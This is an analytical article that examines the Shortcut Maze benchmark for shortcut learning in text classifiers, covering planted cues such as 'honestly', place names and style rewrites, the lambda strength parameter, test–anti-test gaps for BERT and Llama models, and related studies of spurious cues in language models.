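2. Look up the base probability for the review's rating, which is 0% for 1 star, 25% for 2, 50% for 3, 75% for 4 and 100% for 5.
3. Multiply that probability by λ, the *shortcut strength*, a number between 0 and 1.
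4. With the resulting probability, pick a sentence of the review at random and put "honestly" at the start of it. Otherwise leave the review without the word.

The probability of planting the word in a review with rating r is λ(r − 1)/4. For a 4-star review and λ = 0.8, this is 0.75 × 0.8, or 60%. For a 1-star review, it is zero at every λ.

The ordinary test set keeps the original order of the base probabilities. The *anti-test set* is a second version of the test data with that order reversed, so every 1-star review contains "honestly" and no 5-star review does. Half of the reviews in each version contain the word, so a difference in a model's scores cannot be due to the word being more common in one version. The *test–anti gap*, written Δ, is the model's score on the ordinary test set minus its score on the anti-test set.

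Consider a program that ignores everything in a review except this word. It predicts 5 stars if "honestly" is present and 1 star otherwise. Imagine 100 reviews of each rating, with λ = 1:

| True rating | Test reviews with "honestly" | Correct predictions, test | Anti-test reviews with "honestly" | Correct predictions, anti-test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| 2 | 25 | 0 | 75 | 0 |
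| 3 | 50 | 0 | 50 | 0 |
| 4 | 75 | 0 | 25 | 0 |
| 5 | 100 | 100 | 0 | 0 |

The program is right on 200 of the 500 test reviews, or 40%, and on none of the anti-test reviews. Guessing at random would score 20% on both. No other rule that uses only the word "honestly" can beat 40% on the test set, because 5 stars is the most common rating among reviews with the word and 1 star among those without it.

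So the word alone is a poor guide to the rating, and any model that scores well above 40% on the test set must also be using the rest of the review. But the word can still affect the prediction when the rest of the review fits two ratings equally well, such as 3 stars and 4 stars. In the training data with λ = 1, "honestly" occurs in half of the 3-star reviews and three-quarters of the 4-star ones, so its presence favours 4 stars by three to two and its absence favours 3 stars by two to one. A model that follows these odds will be right more often on the test set and wrong more often on the anti-test set. The benchmark can therefore produce a gap between the two scores even for a model that makes good use of the review.

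On Go Emotions the base probabilities are 0%, 33.3%, 66.7% and 100%, from "neutral" to "excitement". If the four emotions were equally common, the matching rule ("excitement" if the word is present, "neutral" if not) would score 50% on the test set and again 0% on the anti-test set, with chance at 25%. A model that relies on the shortcut equally on both datasets can therefore show a larger gap between test and anti-test scores on Go Emotions than on Yelp, simply because Go Emotions has fewer labels.

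### What λ changes

Zhou and colleagues describe λ as the strength of the shortcut, and they use values of 1.0, 0.8 and 0.6 for the training sets. However, "honestly" is an equally reliable sign of a high rating at all three values. The word appears with probability λ × 1 in a 5-star review and λ × 0.25 in a 2-star review, so λ cancels and the ratio is always four to one. λ also cancels for any other pair of ratings. If a review contains the word, the chances that it has 1, 2, 3, 4 or 5 stars are therefore always 0%, 10%, 20%, 30% and 40%, respectively.

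As λ falls, fewer reviews contain the word "honestly", and a model can infer less from its absence. A review without the word cannot have 5 stars at λ = 1, but it can at λ = 0.6, because 40% of 5-star reviews then lack it.

| λ | Reviews with "honestly" | Chance of 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 stars if the word is absent | Information about the rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 50% | 40%, 30%, 20%, 10%, 0% | 0.48 bits |
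| 0.8 | 40% | 33%, 27%, 20%, 13%, 7% | 0.29 bits |
| 0.6 | 30% | 29%, 24%, 20%, 16%, 11% | 0.19 bits |

The last column is the *mutual information* between the word and the rating, which measures how much uncertainty about the rating disappears, on average, when one learns whether the word is present. One bit is the uncertainty of a fair coin toss. If R is the rating and W records whether the word is present, then

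I(R; W) = H(R) − P(present) H(R | present) − P(absent) H(R | absent),

where H is the uncertainty in bits. Five equally likely ratings have an uncertainty of log₂ 5, or about 2.32 bits. At λ = 1, about 1.85 bits remain whether the word is present or absent, so the cue removes about 0.48 bits, roughly a fifth of the total. Cutting λ from 1 to 0.8 removes almost two-fifths of the information, because the absence of the word no longer rules out 5 stars. The three settings are therefore less evenly spaced than they look.

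The test and anti-test sets always use λ = 1, which allows a fair comparison between models trained at different strengths. But for a model trained at λ = 0.6, even the ordinary test set differs in distribution from the training data. The word "honestly" appears in 50% of the test reviews rather than 30%, and its absence is a stronger sign of a low rating than it was in training.

For the category cue, every review mentions either a country or a city, and λ scales the probability of a country. Reviews that mention a city play the same role as reviews without "honestly". At λ = 0.6, 30% of the Yelp reviews mention a country and 70% mention a city. The register and author style cues work the same way, with λ scaling the probability of formal text and Shakespearean text, respectively.

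A different design would vary how often a cue occurs separately from how reliable it is. Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2025) did this in *Short-circuiting Shortcuts* with actors' names in film reviews, pairing one actor with positive reviews and another with negative ones. They controlled the *frequency*, the share of training reviews with a planted name, and the *purity*, the share of a name's appearances that have the matching label. On Yelp, λ changes the frequency of "honestly" but not its purity.

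The two studies also use very different cues. In one experiment by Eshuijs and colleagues, the names were in only 0.3% of the training reviews but always came with the same label. "Honestly" is in 30% to 50% of the Yelp reviews, but only 40% of the reviews that contain it have 5 stars. Eshuijs and colleagues found that GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI, relied almost entirely on the names when they were in 1% of the reviews. Since the names were far more reliable than "honestly", this result can't be used to predict how well a model will learn the Yelp cue. But it does suggest that "honestly" is far from a rare or hidden cue at λ = 0.6, where there are still thousands of examples of it.

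### Synonyms, countries and cities

The synonym cue replaces "honestly" with a random choice from 15 phrases, including "to be honest", "candidly" and "to come clean". Zhou and colleagues wanted to test whether models can recognise the set of synonyms and base predictions on it. But the same 15 phrases appear in training and testing. At λ = 1, about 4,750 of the 9,500 Yelp training reviews contain a phrase, or over 300 per phrase on average. A model could therefore learn the phrases as 15 separate cues, so success with this cue is only weak evidence that it recognises them as synonyms.

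The category cue is a better test of this kind. Each text begins with "I wrote this review in" followed by the name of a country or city. The training sets use 150 countries and 60 cities, and the test sets use 46 other countries and 40 other cities. The country names come from a US government list. Most of the city names came from ChatGPT, and the researchers added and removed some by hand.

The training and test sets must use different names. If France and Portugal appeared in both, a model could memorize as separate facts that each goes with a high rating, just as it can memorize 15 phrases. If Portugal appears only in the test set, the model can use the cue only by treating Portugal like the countries it saw in training and unlike the cities. The presence of the opening sentence doesn't predict the rating, because every text has it.

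This does not require a deep understanding of what a country is. Language models represent words as lists of numbers called *embeddings*, and words with related meanings tend to have similar embeddings. Zhou, Xu and colleagues use this to explain why shortcuts carry over to new words. In their example, a model learns from texts about burgers and salsa to associate food with positive reviews, and then misjudges a complaint about a "Thai steak", which it never saw in training. They also found that in a model trained on shoe reviews, the embeddings of words about the same aspect, such as size or colour, formed clusters.

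If country names form such a cluster after pretraining, fine-tuning only has to link the cluster to high ratings. Spelling could also help, since endings like "-land" and "-stan" are more common in country names than in city names. So a gap on this cue shows that a model has generalised from the names it saw, but not how it did so.

The occurrence cues are still rather mechanical. Zhou and colleagues criticise earlier work for inserting cues without regard to the meaning of the text, and say they integrate theirs as seamlessly as possible. But they put "honestly" before a random sentence, and they open every text in the category version with a fixed sentence about a place. These cues are less conspicuous than "cf" or a dollar sign, but someone who read a few dozen of the reviews would probably notice them.

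### Rewriting reviews in another style

For the style cues, Zhou and colleagues had to change the whole text, so they used Llama 2 70B, a Meta language model with 70 billion weights, to rewrite it. They prompted the model to use complex sentences and professional language for the formal version and short sentences and spoken words for the casual version, while keeping the original meaning in both. For the other pair, they prompted it to write the text "as if it was written by" William Shakespeare or Ernest Hemingway, with no instruction about meaning.

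Each rewrite keeps the label of the original review, so the label is wrong if the rewrite turns a 3-star opinion into a 4-star one. To check the rewrites, the researchers read a sample themselves and had a GPT-4 model from OpenAI grade the training data from 1 to 5 on four questions. Two were about how similar the meaning and attitude were to the original, and two were about whether the rewrite had added or left out information. The table gives the average grades for meaning and attitude.

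| Style | Yelp, meaning | Yelp, attitude | Go Emotions, meaning | Go Emotions, attitude |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hemingway | 5.00 | 5.00 | 4.00 | 4.04 |
| Shakespeare | 4.81 | 4.12 | 4.00 | 4.20 |
| Formal | 4.00 | 4.10 | 4.00 | 4.05 |

Zhou and colleagues conclude from these "very high scores" that the rewritten data is faithful to the original, but the grades are less reassuring. On their scale, a 4 means "75% similar", which leaves plenty of room for a review to move by one star. The casual style, which is half of the register cue, has no grades. The round averages are also suspicious. An average of 5.00 over thousands of reviews means that nearly every one got full marks, and the repeated 4.00s suggest that the grader often gave the same grade regardless of the text, in which case it would not pick out the bad rewrites.

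The researchers describe their checks as "relatively basic" and say they have no good way to measure how closely a text matches an author's style. They also report that a low limit on output length could cut off a long review before its main point, while a high limit led the model to pad short reviews with irrelevant text. They accept that the true ratings of middling reviews may have changed, but say this would not affect their conclusions.

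That is probably right if the errors are random, since they would then lower the scores on both test sets. It is less clear if one style shifts opinions in a particular direction. Suppose Shakespearean rewrites make every review sound more favourable. This does little harm in the test set, where that style goes with high ratings. But in the anti-test set it goes with low ratings, so bad reviews sound better than their labels suggest. A model that used only the opinion in each review would then score lower on the anti-test set than on the test set, even though it did not use style as a shortcut.

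### Beer reviews with a second subject

The concept cues combine passages from different reviews without changing their wording. The beer data goes back to *Rationalizing Neural Predictions* (Lei, Barzilay and Jaakkola, 2016), which used about 1.5 million reviews from the website BeerAdvocate. Reviewers there rate several aspects of a beer, including appearance, smell and palate (how the beer feels in the mouth), at up to five stars each. Lei and colleagues converted the stars to a scale from 0 to 1, so the benchmark's four labels, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 1.0, correspond to two, three, four and five stars.

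Bao, Chang and colleagues (2018), in *Deriving Machine Attention from Human Rationales*, made a separate dataset of beer reviews for each of three aspects (look, aroma and palate) and marked the words that justify the rating, called *rationales*. Zhou and colleagues keep only the sentences that contain rationales, which gives them short passages about a single aspect that they can combine as they like. Bao and colleagues had people mark only 200 reviews per aspect and used a program for their larger training sets, so a program probably chose most of the passages in the benchmark. Where the marking is wrong, a passage may miss the reviewer's main point.

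The task is always to predict the palate rating. For the concept occurrence cue, each palate passage gets a companion passage about either aroma or appearance. At λ = 1, the companion is about aroma in 0%, 33%, 67% and 100% of examples at the four palate ratings, from lowest to highest. Zhou and colleagues choose the companion at random, regardless of its own rating, so a positive palate passage may come with a negative aroma passage. The cue is the companion's subject, not its opinion. As with "honestly", λ scales these percentages, and the anti-test set reverses them.

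In concept correlation, the companion is always about aroma, and the cue is how favourable it is. At λ = 1, the aroma rating always equals the palate rating. In the anti-test set, palate ratings of 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 1.0 go with aroma ratings of 0.8, 1.0, 0.4 and 0.6, respectively.

For this cue, λ is the probability that a training example gets an aroma passage with the same rating. Unlike with "honestly", lowering λ makes the cue less reliable but not less frequent, since every example still has an aroma passage. The cue is also much stronger than "honestly" to begin with. A program that judged aroma perfectly and ignored the palate would score 100% on the test set and 0% on the anti-test set, while the best rule based on "honestly" gets 40% and 0%. A model can therefore show a larger gap for concept correlation than for a single term without being more prone to concept shortcuts.

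Concept correlation is also the most natural of the seven cues. In Lei and colleagues' data, ratings for different aspects of a beer have an average pairwise correlation of 0.635 and a maximum of 0.791. People who like how a beer smells usually also like how it feels in the mouth. The benchmark exaggerates this link at λ = 1 and reverses it in the anti-test set, where every beer's palate and aroma ratings are exactly two stars apart.

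At λ = 1, the training labels also fit two tasks equally well. If the aroma rating always equals the palate rating, a model that learns to rate aroma makes no more mistakes in training than one that learns to rate the palate. Unless the prompt names the palate, the examples don't show which rating the researchers intended. The star and moon pictures of Geirhos and colleagues had the same ambiguity.

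## What models scored on the Shortcut Maze, and what the scores mean

Zhou and colleagues tested seven systems on the benchmark in 2024. One was BERT, which has 110 million weights. Three were larger language models from Meta: Llama 2 7B, Llama 2 13B and the newer Llama 3 8B, which have 7, 13 and 8 billion weights. The other three use methods meant to resist shortcuts. A2R and CR first select the parts of a text that seem to justify a label, and AFR retrains BERT's last layer with more emphasis on the examples BERT handled badly. All seven are small and old by the standards of 2026, so the scores are mainly of historical interest.

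The researchers fine-tuned each system on each training set and compared its scores on the ordinary test set and the anti-test set. They report accuracy, which is the share of texts the model labels correctly, and *macro F1*, which is the average of the F1 scores for all labels. Macro F1 gives every label equal weight, however many texts have it. A label's F1 is 2PR/(P + R), where precision P is the share of the model's predictions of that label that are right, and recall R is the share of texts with that label that the model finds. F1 is high only if both precision and recall are high.

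### Scores at full strength

The table gives the test–anti gap in accuracy, in percentage points, for seven of the twelve combinations of dataset and cue. All the models were trained at λ = 1.

| Cue and dataset | BERT | Llama 2 7B | Llama 2 13B | Llama 3 8B | A2R | CR | AFR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Honestly", Yelp | 27.0 | 4.6 | 55.7 | 5.5 | 9.7 | 10.7 | 27.2 |
| Country or city, Yelp | 26.9 | 7.4 | 7.8 | 2.1 | 0.4 | 8.6 | 24.9 |
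| Author style, Yelp | 27.1 | 5.6 | 10.6 | 9.9 | 32.6 | 9.0 | 26.4 |
| "Honestly", Go Emotions | 71.2 | 48.9 | 20.7 | 34.6 | 18.8 | 27.7 | 69.5 |
| Country or city, Go Emotions | 57.8 | 2.0 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 24.6 | 42.1 |
| Author style, Go Emotions | 55.0 | 44.7 | 35.4 | 57.2 | 52.0 | 18.8 | 54.0 |
| Opinion of the aroma, Beer | 21.7 | 2.4 | 9.1 | 27.8 | 16.9 | 10.3 | 22.6 |

BERT lost more than ten points on all twelve combinations. Apart from one strange result for Llama 2 13B, the Llama models lost much less than BERT on Yelp. On Go Emotions, however, the author-style shortcut lowered their scores nearly as much as BERT's.

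BERT's result for countries and cities is the most informative about generalisation, because none of the place names in the test sets occur in training. BERT must have learned something about countries in general, and it relied on that about as heavily as on the single word "honestly". The Llama models hardly used this cue, although they can surely recognise country names. One possible reason is that their Yelp prompt asked for a rating "according to this review", with 1 the lowest satisfaction and 5 the highest, whereas BERT had to learn the task from examples. Zhou and colleagues did not test this explanation.

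A model can have a small gap and still be inaccurate. A program that gives every review 3 stars has a gap of zero. On Yelp with countries and cities, A2R scored 50.5% on the ordinary test and 50.1% on the anti-test, while Llama 3 8B scored 71.3% and 69.2%. Llama 3 relied more on the cue but was far more accurate on both sets.

### What the original texts add

Zhou and colleagues also tested many of the models on the original texts, before planting any shortcuts in them. Here are four sets of accuracies for "honestly" at λ = 1.

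| Model and dataset | Ordinary test | Original texts | Anti-test |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, Yelp | 63.4% | 54.0% | 36.4% |
| Llama 2 7B, Yelp | 71.9% | 69.9% | 67.3% |
| BERT, Go Emotions | 91.4% | 88.8% | 20.3% |
| Llama 2 7B, Go Emotions | 86.8% | 86.0% | 37.9% |

BERT's score on the original Yelp reviews probably understates how well it can rate them by reading. Every 5-star review in its training data contained "honestly", and hardly any original review does, so BERT may rate the good ones too low. When trained at λ = 0.6, BERT scored 61.0% on the same reviews, which is a better baseline. Against that baseline, the word raised BERT's score by about 2 points when it helped and lowered it by about 25 when it misled, compared with 9 and 18 points against the first score. The same calculation for Llama 2 7B gives a gain of about 2 points and a loss of about 3.

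Llama 2 7B had an accuracy of 86.0% on ordinary Go Emotions texts, so a developer who tested it on those would have found nothing wrong. Its accuracy fell below 40% only when "honestly" appeared with the wrong emotions.

This is probably because most of the texts are neutral. Neutral texts never contained "honestly" in training, so a model that links the word's absence with "neutral" should do well on a test set without it. The anti-test set puts the word into every neutral text. BERT's scores fit this explanation. Its anti-test accuracy of 20.3% is well below its macro F1 of 0.353, which happens when a model does worst on the most common label.

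### Exceptions in the training data

BERT's gap for "honestly" on Yelp shrinks quickly as the shortcut gets weaker, from 27.0 points at λ = 1 to 8.5 at 0.8 and 2.8 at 0.6. The information the word carries about the rating falls more slowly, by about 60% over the same range.

At λ = 1, every 5-star review in the training data contains "honestly" and no 1-star review does. At λ = 0.8, about 380 of the 1,900 5-star reviews lack the word, and those exceptions seem to have been enough to weaken BERT's reliance on it considerably. No 1-star training review contains the word at any λ. But at λ = 0.6 BERT can't have strictly followed the rule that a review containing "honestly" is never 1-star, because it would then have got every 1-star review in the anti-test set wrong, and those are a fifth of the set.

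Other cues responded to λ in very different ways, as these gaps in percentage points show.

| Model and cue | λ = 1 | λ = 0.8 | λ = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, "honestly", Go Emotions | 71.2 | 30.8 | 5.5 |
| Llama 3 8B, opinion of the aroma, Beer | 27.8 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| BERT, author style, Go Emotions | 55.0 | 36.3 | 18.6 |
| Llama 3 8B, author style, Go Emotions | 57.2 | 44.2 | 22.8 |

For the beer reviews, a modest number of mismatched passages nearly eliminated the gap. The mismatches show that the task is to rate the palate and not the aroma, which is unclear from the data at λ = 1.

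The author-style shortcut on Go Emotions is much more persistent, perhaps because rewriting the texts makes the emotion harder to recognise, so models rely more on the style. Llama 3 8B scored 84.0% on the original texts but only 74.8% on the rewritten ones, even when the style pointed to the right answer.

The results at λ = 1 describe an extreme case, in which some combinations of cue and label never occur in training. Some natural cues come close, such as "nobody" in SNLI, which almost always appears with the label "contradiction". Including exceptions in the training data does not always remove the problem. Eshuijs and colleagues planted actors' names in only 0.1% of GPT-2's training reviews and gave the wrong label to a fifth of each name's appearances. The names still reduced accuracy by 4% on reviews where they conflicted with the sentiment.

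### Which words moved the ratings

The gap shows that a cue changed a model's scores. To see how it changed individual predictions, Zhou and colleagues used *SHAP*, a method that estimates how much each word in a text contributed to a prediction. Roughly, SHAP compares the model's output with and without a word, alongside many different subsets of the other words, and averages the differences to give the word a value. A word with a positive value pushes the model towards a label, and a word with a negative value pushes it away.

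The researchers applied SHAP to BERT and AFR on 100 Yelp reviews with planted cues. For BERT trained at λ = 1, "honestly" had an average SHAP value of +1.579 for 5 stars, +0.416 for 4 stars and −0.851 for 1 star, which matches the pattern they planted. At λ = 0.8, the value for 5 stars fell to +0.533. Country names raised BERT's score for 5 stars (+0.193) and city names lowered it (−0.111), so the model used both halves of that cue.

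Zhou and colleagues compare these values with the average for all other words, which is less than 0.01 in either direction at λ = 1. That comparison exaggerates the cue's importance. Words like "delicious" and "awful" have opposite effects, so their average can be close to zero even if each strongly influences the reviews it occurs in. It would be fairer to compare the cue with individual opinion words, or with the average size of the other words' values regardless of sign.

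*Will You Find These Shortcuts?* (2021) also gives a more general reason for caution. It tested four popular methods of highlighting important words, and how well they found planted shortcuts depended on how they were configured. Some configurations that earlier work had dismissed did better than the recommended ones. For "honestly", though, SHAP and the anti-test scores agree, and they are different kinds of evidence. Zhou and colleagues did not run SHAP on the Llama models, so those models have only the anti-test scores.

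### Are all the models vulnerable?

Zhou and colleagues conclude that none of the models is robust to every kind of shortcut. The results at λ = 1 support this well, but the degree of vulnerability varies widely. All 36 gaps in macro F1 for the three Llama models are positive. The researchers mark 29 as statistically significant, and 13 of the 36 are below 0.05. On Go Emotions, Llama 3 8B has significant drops of 0.011 for countries and cities and 0.367 for author style, but only the second would worry most developers.

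The robust methods were also uneven. Measured by accuracy, CR had a smaller gap than BERT on all twelve combinations, A2R on nine and AFR on six. A2R almost completely resisted the country and city cue, probably because it selects whole sentences and could discard the one that named the place. It couldn't do this with author style, which runs through the whole text, and on Yelp it did worse than BERT on that cue.

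### Does size help?

The claim that greater size does not ensure robustness rests mainly on the two Llama 2 models. For author style, the larger model has a larger gap than the smaller one on Yelp (10.6 points against 5.6) but a smaller gap on Go Emotions (35.4 against 44.7). These mixed results show that size does not guarantee robustness, but two models from one family are too few to establish a trend. The results also varied a lot between runs. Llama 2 13B's gap for "honestly" on Go Emotions averaged 20.7 points, with a standard deviation of about 25.

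Comparing Llama 2 7B with BERT suggests the opposite. Llama 2 7B has over 60 times as many weights, and its gap in macro F1 is smaller on all twelve combinations. This difference can't be attributed to size alone, because the Llama models also had more pretraining data, a different design and a prompt.

By far the largest Llama gap in macro F1, 0.562 for Llama 2 13B with "honestly" on Yelp, is probably a mistake. Zhou and colleagues do not mark it as significant, and its variance entry is a division-by-zero error, which suggests there was only one run. If the gap were correct, it would be strong evidence that a larger model can be worse.

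The accuracies behind it are also inconsistent with each other. The model scored 72.7% on the ordinary test and 17.6% on the original reviews, below the 20% expected from guessing. Reviews without "honestly" have practically the same text in both sets, so they could contribute at most 17.6 points to the ordinary score. Reviews with "honestly" make up half of the test set, so they could contribute at most 50. The total cannot exceed 67.6%, so at least one of the two accuracies must be wrong or come from a different run. The same model trained at λ = 0.8 had a gap of 4.0 points.

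Many of the Llama results also show an unexpectedly large gap between accuracy and macro F1. Yelp's test set has the same number of reviews for each rating, so the two scores should be close, as they are for BERT (63.4% and 0.625 with "honestly"). For Llama 2 7B they are 71.9% and 0.514.

Stray answers may explain the discrepancy. The researchers converted one character of each Llama answer to a number, and common software for macro F1 treats each distinct number as a label. If a model answered "0" even once, the average would include an extra label with an F1 of zero. Two such labels would lower an average of 0.72 over five labels to 0.51 over seven. This is a guess, since Zhou and colleagues do not discuss the discrepancy, but accuracy seems the safer measure for the Llama models. The choice matters for register on Yelp, where Llama 3 8B has a gap of 0.251 in macro F1 but only 8.6 points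 in accuracy.

### Do better models pick up subtler cues?

Llama 3 8B did better than Llama 2 7B on some of the simpler cues but worse on author style and the concept cues. Zhou and colleagues suggest that better pretraining may help a model detect subtle features, and so make it more susceptible to shortcuts based on them.

The differences do not depend on the choice of measure. In accuracy, Llama 3's gap for author style is larger on both Yelp (9.9 points against 5.6) and Go Emotions (57.2 against 44.7), as is its gap for opinions about aroma (27.8 against 2.4). But the aroma result is an average over runs with a standard deviation of about 13 points, and the gap vanishes at λ = 0.8.

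The explanation also fits the other results poorly. Llama 3 did better than Llama 2 7B at recognising an unfamiliar country, which takes some abstraction. BERT is the least capable of the four ordinary language models, yet its gap is larger than Llama 3's on ten of the twelve combinations.

Bell, Bouchacourt and Sagun (2024) argue in *Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks* that the difficulty a spurious correlation causes depends on how often the cue goes with the label, how easily the model can detect the cue, and how easily it can learn the intended task. This helps explain why there is no simple relationship between a model's capability and its reliance on the cue. A more capable model detects the cue more easily, which increases its reliance, but it also learns the task more easily, which reduces it. Whether it relies on the cue more or less than a weaker model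 depends on which of these two abilities improves more.

To test the suggestion, someone would have to measure how well each model can tell Shakespeare from Hemingway, or a good aroma from a bad one, and check whether the models that do this best also have the largest gaps. Zhou and colleagues did not report such a test, so their suggestion remains a plausible hypothesis.

### Later tests

There appear to be no published scores on the Shortcut Maze for any model newer than Llama 3. Two of the benchmark's creators, Zhou and Zhu, reused parts of it in *Fighting Spurious Correlations in Text Classification via a Causal Learning Perspective* (2024). They trained BERT on the author-style version of Yelp, keeping only the 2-star and 4-star reviews, and on the beer reviews where the cue is the subject of the companion passage. They ran each experiment once.

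Zhou and Zhu measured *worst-group accuracy*, the accuracy on the combination of cue and label where the model does worst. With ordinary training, it was 85.0% on Yelp, compared with 92.0% overall, and 90.0% on the beer reviews, compared with 95.4% overall. On CivilComments, where the cues are real mentions of identity groups, they report a worst-group accuracy of 57.4%, compared with 92.6% overall.

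The planted cues hurt BERT's performance less here partly because many of its training examples contradicted the shortcut. Even at λ = 1, a quarter of the 2-star reviews are Shakespearean and a quarter of the 4-star reviews are in Hemingway's style.

This matters for anyone using the data to compare methods of removing shortcuts. Bell and colleagues argue that a benchmark for this purpose should make ordinary training fail on some group, give different methods different scores, and agree with other benchmarks of similar difficulty. On the two-rating Yelp data, the four methods that Zhou and Zhu compared had worst-group accuracies between 85.0% and 88.7%, a narrow range for single runs. Nobody seems to have checked whether the Shortcut Maze agrees with other such benchmarks. That condition is hard to meet. Bell and colleagues found that the best method on one popular image benchmark was the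 second worst on another.

### Is it a mistake to use a cue that works?

One possible objection is that the benchmark penalises models for learning correctly, since "honestly" does predict the rating in the training data. At λ = 1, a learner that relied completely on this pattern would never give 5 stars to a review without the word, or 1 star to a review with it. It would therefore get every 1-star and 5-star review in the anti-test set wrong and score at most 60%.

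BERT's 36.4% is compatible with such a policy. Llama 2 7B scored 67.3%, so it must often have given ratings that went against every example it had trained on. On this view, Llama's advantage comes from what it had already learned about reviews or from its prompt, rather than from better use of the training data.

The objection is a good reason not to call reliance on the cue irrational. But the developer wants the model to rate opinions, and the training data is only a means to that. The cue raised each model's accuracy by only about 2 points, and when it was misleading, BERT's accuracy fell about eight times as much as Llama's. The benchmark measures the risk of relying on the cue, whether or not that reliance was statistically justified.

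### Could the rewriting have changed the labels?

Part of the gap for author style could come from rewriting that made Shakespearean reviews sound more favourable, and not from reliance on style.

The scores at different values of λ limit how much of the gap could come from altered opinions. The test and anti-test sets are the same whatever λ a model trained on, so a gap due purely to altered opinions should stay roughly constant. BERT's gap for author style on Yelp falls from 27.1 points to 11.6, and then to 7.2 at λ = 0.6. Altered opinions could therefore plausibly account for at most about 7 points, and may account for less, since BERT probably still relies on style to some extent at λ = 0.6. On Go Emotions the limit is much looser, at 18.6 points.

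A similar experiment supports the style results. In *Generative vs Discriminative?*, Kasa, Raavi and colleagues (2026) used a different model, Claude Sonnet 3.5, to rewrite sentences from film reviews. They reversed the pairing, with Shakespearean language for negative reviews and Generation Z slang for positive ones, and assigned the styles at random in the test set. When 90% of the training examples followed the pattern, worst-group accuracy was about 27% for BERT and almost zero for a version of GPT-2 that picks the label under which the text is most probable. Accuracy fell further as the training correlation grew stronger, which would not happen if the only problem were that rewriting had altered some of the reviews' opinions. BERT and GPT-2 are also old models, so the experiment doesn't show whether current ones would do better.

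### From ratings to other tasks

Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that their benchmark covers only sentiment and emotion. Both are tied unusually closely to writing style, since an excited person writes differently from a bored one. The results might therefore not hold for tasks where style matters less.

Other researchers have studied the same kinds of cue in other tasks. *Truth over Tricks* (2025) measures reliance on sentiment and style in misinformation detection. Song and colleagues' Shortcut Suite tests word, overlap, position and style cues in natural language inference. These studies do not, however, validate the Shortcut Maze's scores. Nobody has shown, for example, that a model with a small gap on Yelp will also be robust when classifying news.

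### Planted cues and released models

Perhaps the most important limitation is that Zhou and colleagues created the correlation and then trained the models on it. The scores therefore measure how readily a model learns a shortcut when its training data contains one, not whether any model in use has learned one.

The best reply comes from *Chunky Post-Training* (Murray, Qi and colleagues, 2026), which studied post-training in models that companies had already released. Post-training is the stage in which developers teach a pretrained model to follow instructions, refuse harmful requests, write code and so on. Developers use a separate batch of examples for each behaviour, and a batch can have accidental features. If the requests for code happen to be formally worded, a model may learn to treat formal wording as a request for code.

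A search for such failures in Claude 4.5, GPT-5.1, Gemini 3, Grok 4.1 and the open model Tülu 3 found some in all of them. When asked whether 5+8=13, Claude Haiku 4.5 replied that this was incorrect and that the correct answer was 13. Given a list of sentences like "If it's sunny, go for a walk", GPT-5.1 turned them into a computer program.

The failures recurred when Murray and colleagues reworded prompts in 20 ways and sampled 100 answers to each version. The failure rate was generally in the tens of percent, except in the mathematics experiment. Because a search had selected these prompts for causing failures, the rates do not show how often ordinary users would see them.

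The causes of failure are clearest for Tülu 3, because its developers published its training data. Murray and colleagues traced several of its failures to particular patterns in that data and tested whether those patterns were responsible by removing data. They could not inspect the commercial models' training data, so the same explanation is likely but unproven for those models.

Their cases also differ from the Shortcut Maze in that a beer review has a definite rating, while post-training examples seldom specify exactly when a model should write code or contradict a user. The model has to infer this from evidence that includes the accidental features of each batch.

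## Shortcuts in prompted models that were not trained on the task

The failures that Murray and colleagues traced in Tülu 3 came from its developers' training data. A prompted model can pick up a cue from its earlier training, as Tülu 3 did, or from the examples in the prompt, which are the only source the user controls. Pretraining text contains many accidental regularities, and so do the collections of solved tasks that developers use to teach models to follow instructions. One of these collections, FlanV2, includes inference pairs from SNLI, where "nobody" almost always appears with the label "contradiction". A model can therefore learn a dataset's regularities even if its user never trained it.

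### Cues planted in the examples

Tang and colleagues called language models "lazy learners" after planting cues in prompt examples. Suppose a prompt contains four film reviews with their labels, and the two positive ones end with the same irrelevant word. The model must then classify a negative review that also ends with that word. If it classifies the review correctly only when the word is removed, the word changed its answer. The researchers ran tests of this kind on GPT-2 and on OPT, a family of open models from Meta, and found that the larger models were more affected.

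One plausible reason is that larger models are better at picking up patterns from a few examples, including accidental patterns. GPT-2 and OPT were also not trained to follow instructions, so they had to infer the task mostly from the examples. A current model usually gets a clear description of what the user wants and can follow it, so a stray word in the examples should affect it less.

### The Shortcut Suite

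In *Do LLMs Overcome Shortcut Learning?*, Yuan, Zhao and colleagues (2024) put the cues in the text to be classified instead of in the examples. Their Shortcut Suite combines a standard set of 3,000 MNLI pairs, balanced across labels, with tests for six types of cue. Three are the HANS rules of thumb about shared words, unbroken stretches of the premise and complete clauses, which the suite tests with pairs from HANS. The table shows the other three.

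| Cue | Test | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Negation | A true statement with a negative word at the end of the hypothesis | "and green is not red" |
| Position | A true phrase, five times over, at the start or end of a sentence | "red is red and red is red" |
| Style | The premise in the style of the Bible | "Thou and thy friends are not welcome here" |

The negation and position tests rely on the fact that if a statement s is always true, then "q and s" is true exactly when q is. Adding "green is not red" to a sentence therefore leaves the correct label unchanged.

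Yuan and colleagues tested eight models from 2023, each with four kinds of prompt: instructions only (*zero-shot*), instructions plus three solved examples (*few-shot*), and each of these with a request to reason step by step (*chain-of-thought*). The table below shows some accuracies for the plain zero-shot prompt. Its "clause" columns separate HANS pairs where the clause rule gives the right answer from those where it gives the wrong one.

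| Model | Standard | Clause rule right | Clause rule wrong | Negation | Position | Style |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 85.6% | 96.7% | 80.0% | 54.3% | 67.4% | 70.0% |
| Gemini-Pro | 76.2% | 77.9% | 47.2% | 53.1% | 56.2% | 62.5% |
| Llama 2 13B | 54.3% | 95.9% | 0.8% | 54.6% | 55.4% | 53.8% |
| Mistral 7B | 49.4% | 48.8% | 75.9% | 38.1% | 40.5% | 43.0% |

GPT-4 scored 31 points lower when hypotheses ended with phrases like "and green is not red". It also answered "contradiction" more often, which would be expected if it linked negative words with that label. Llama 2 13B's score did not drop on the negation test, but it got almost every clause pair wrong when the answer was not "entailment". Mistral 7B had the opposite imbalance, probably because it tended to answer "neutral" on every kind of pair.

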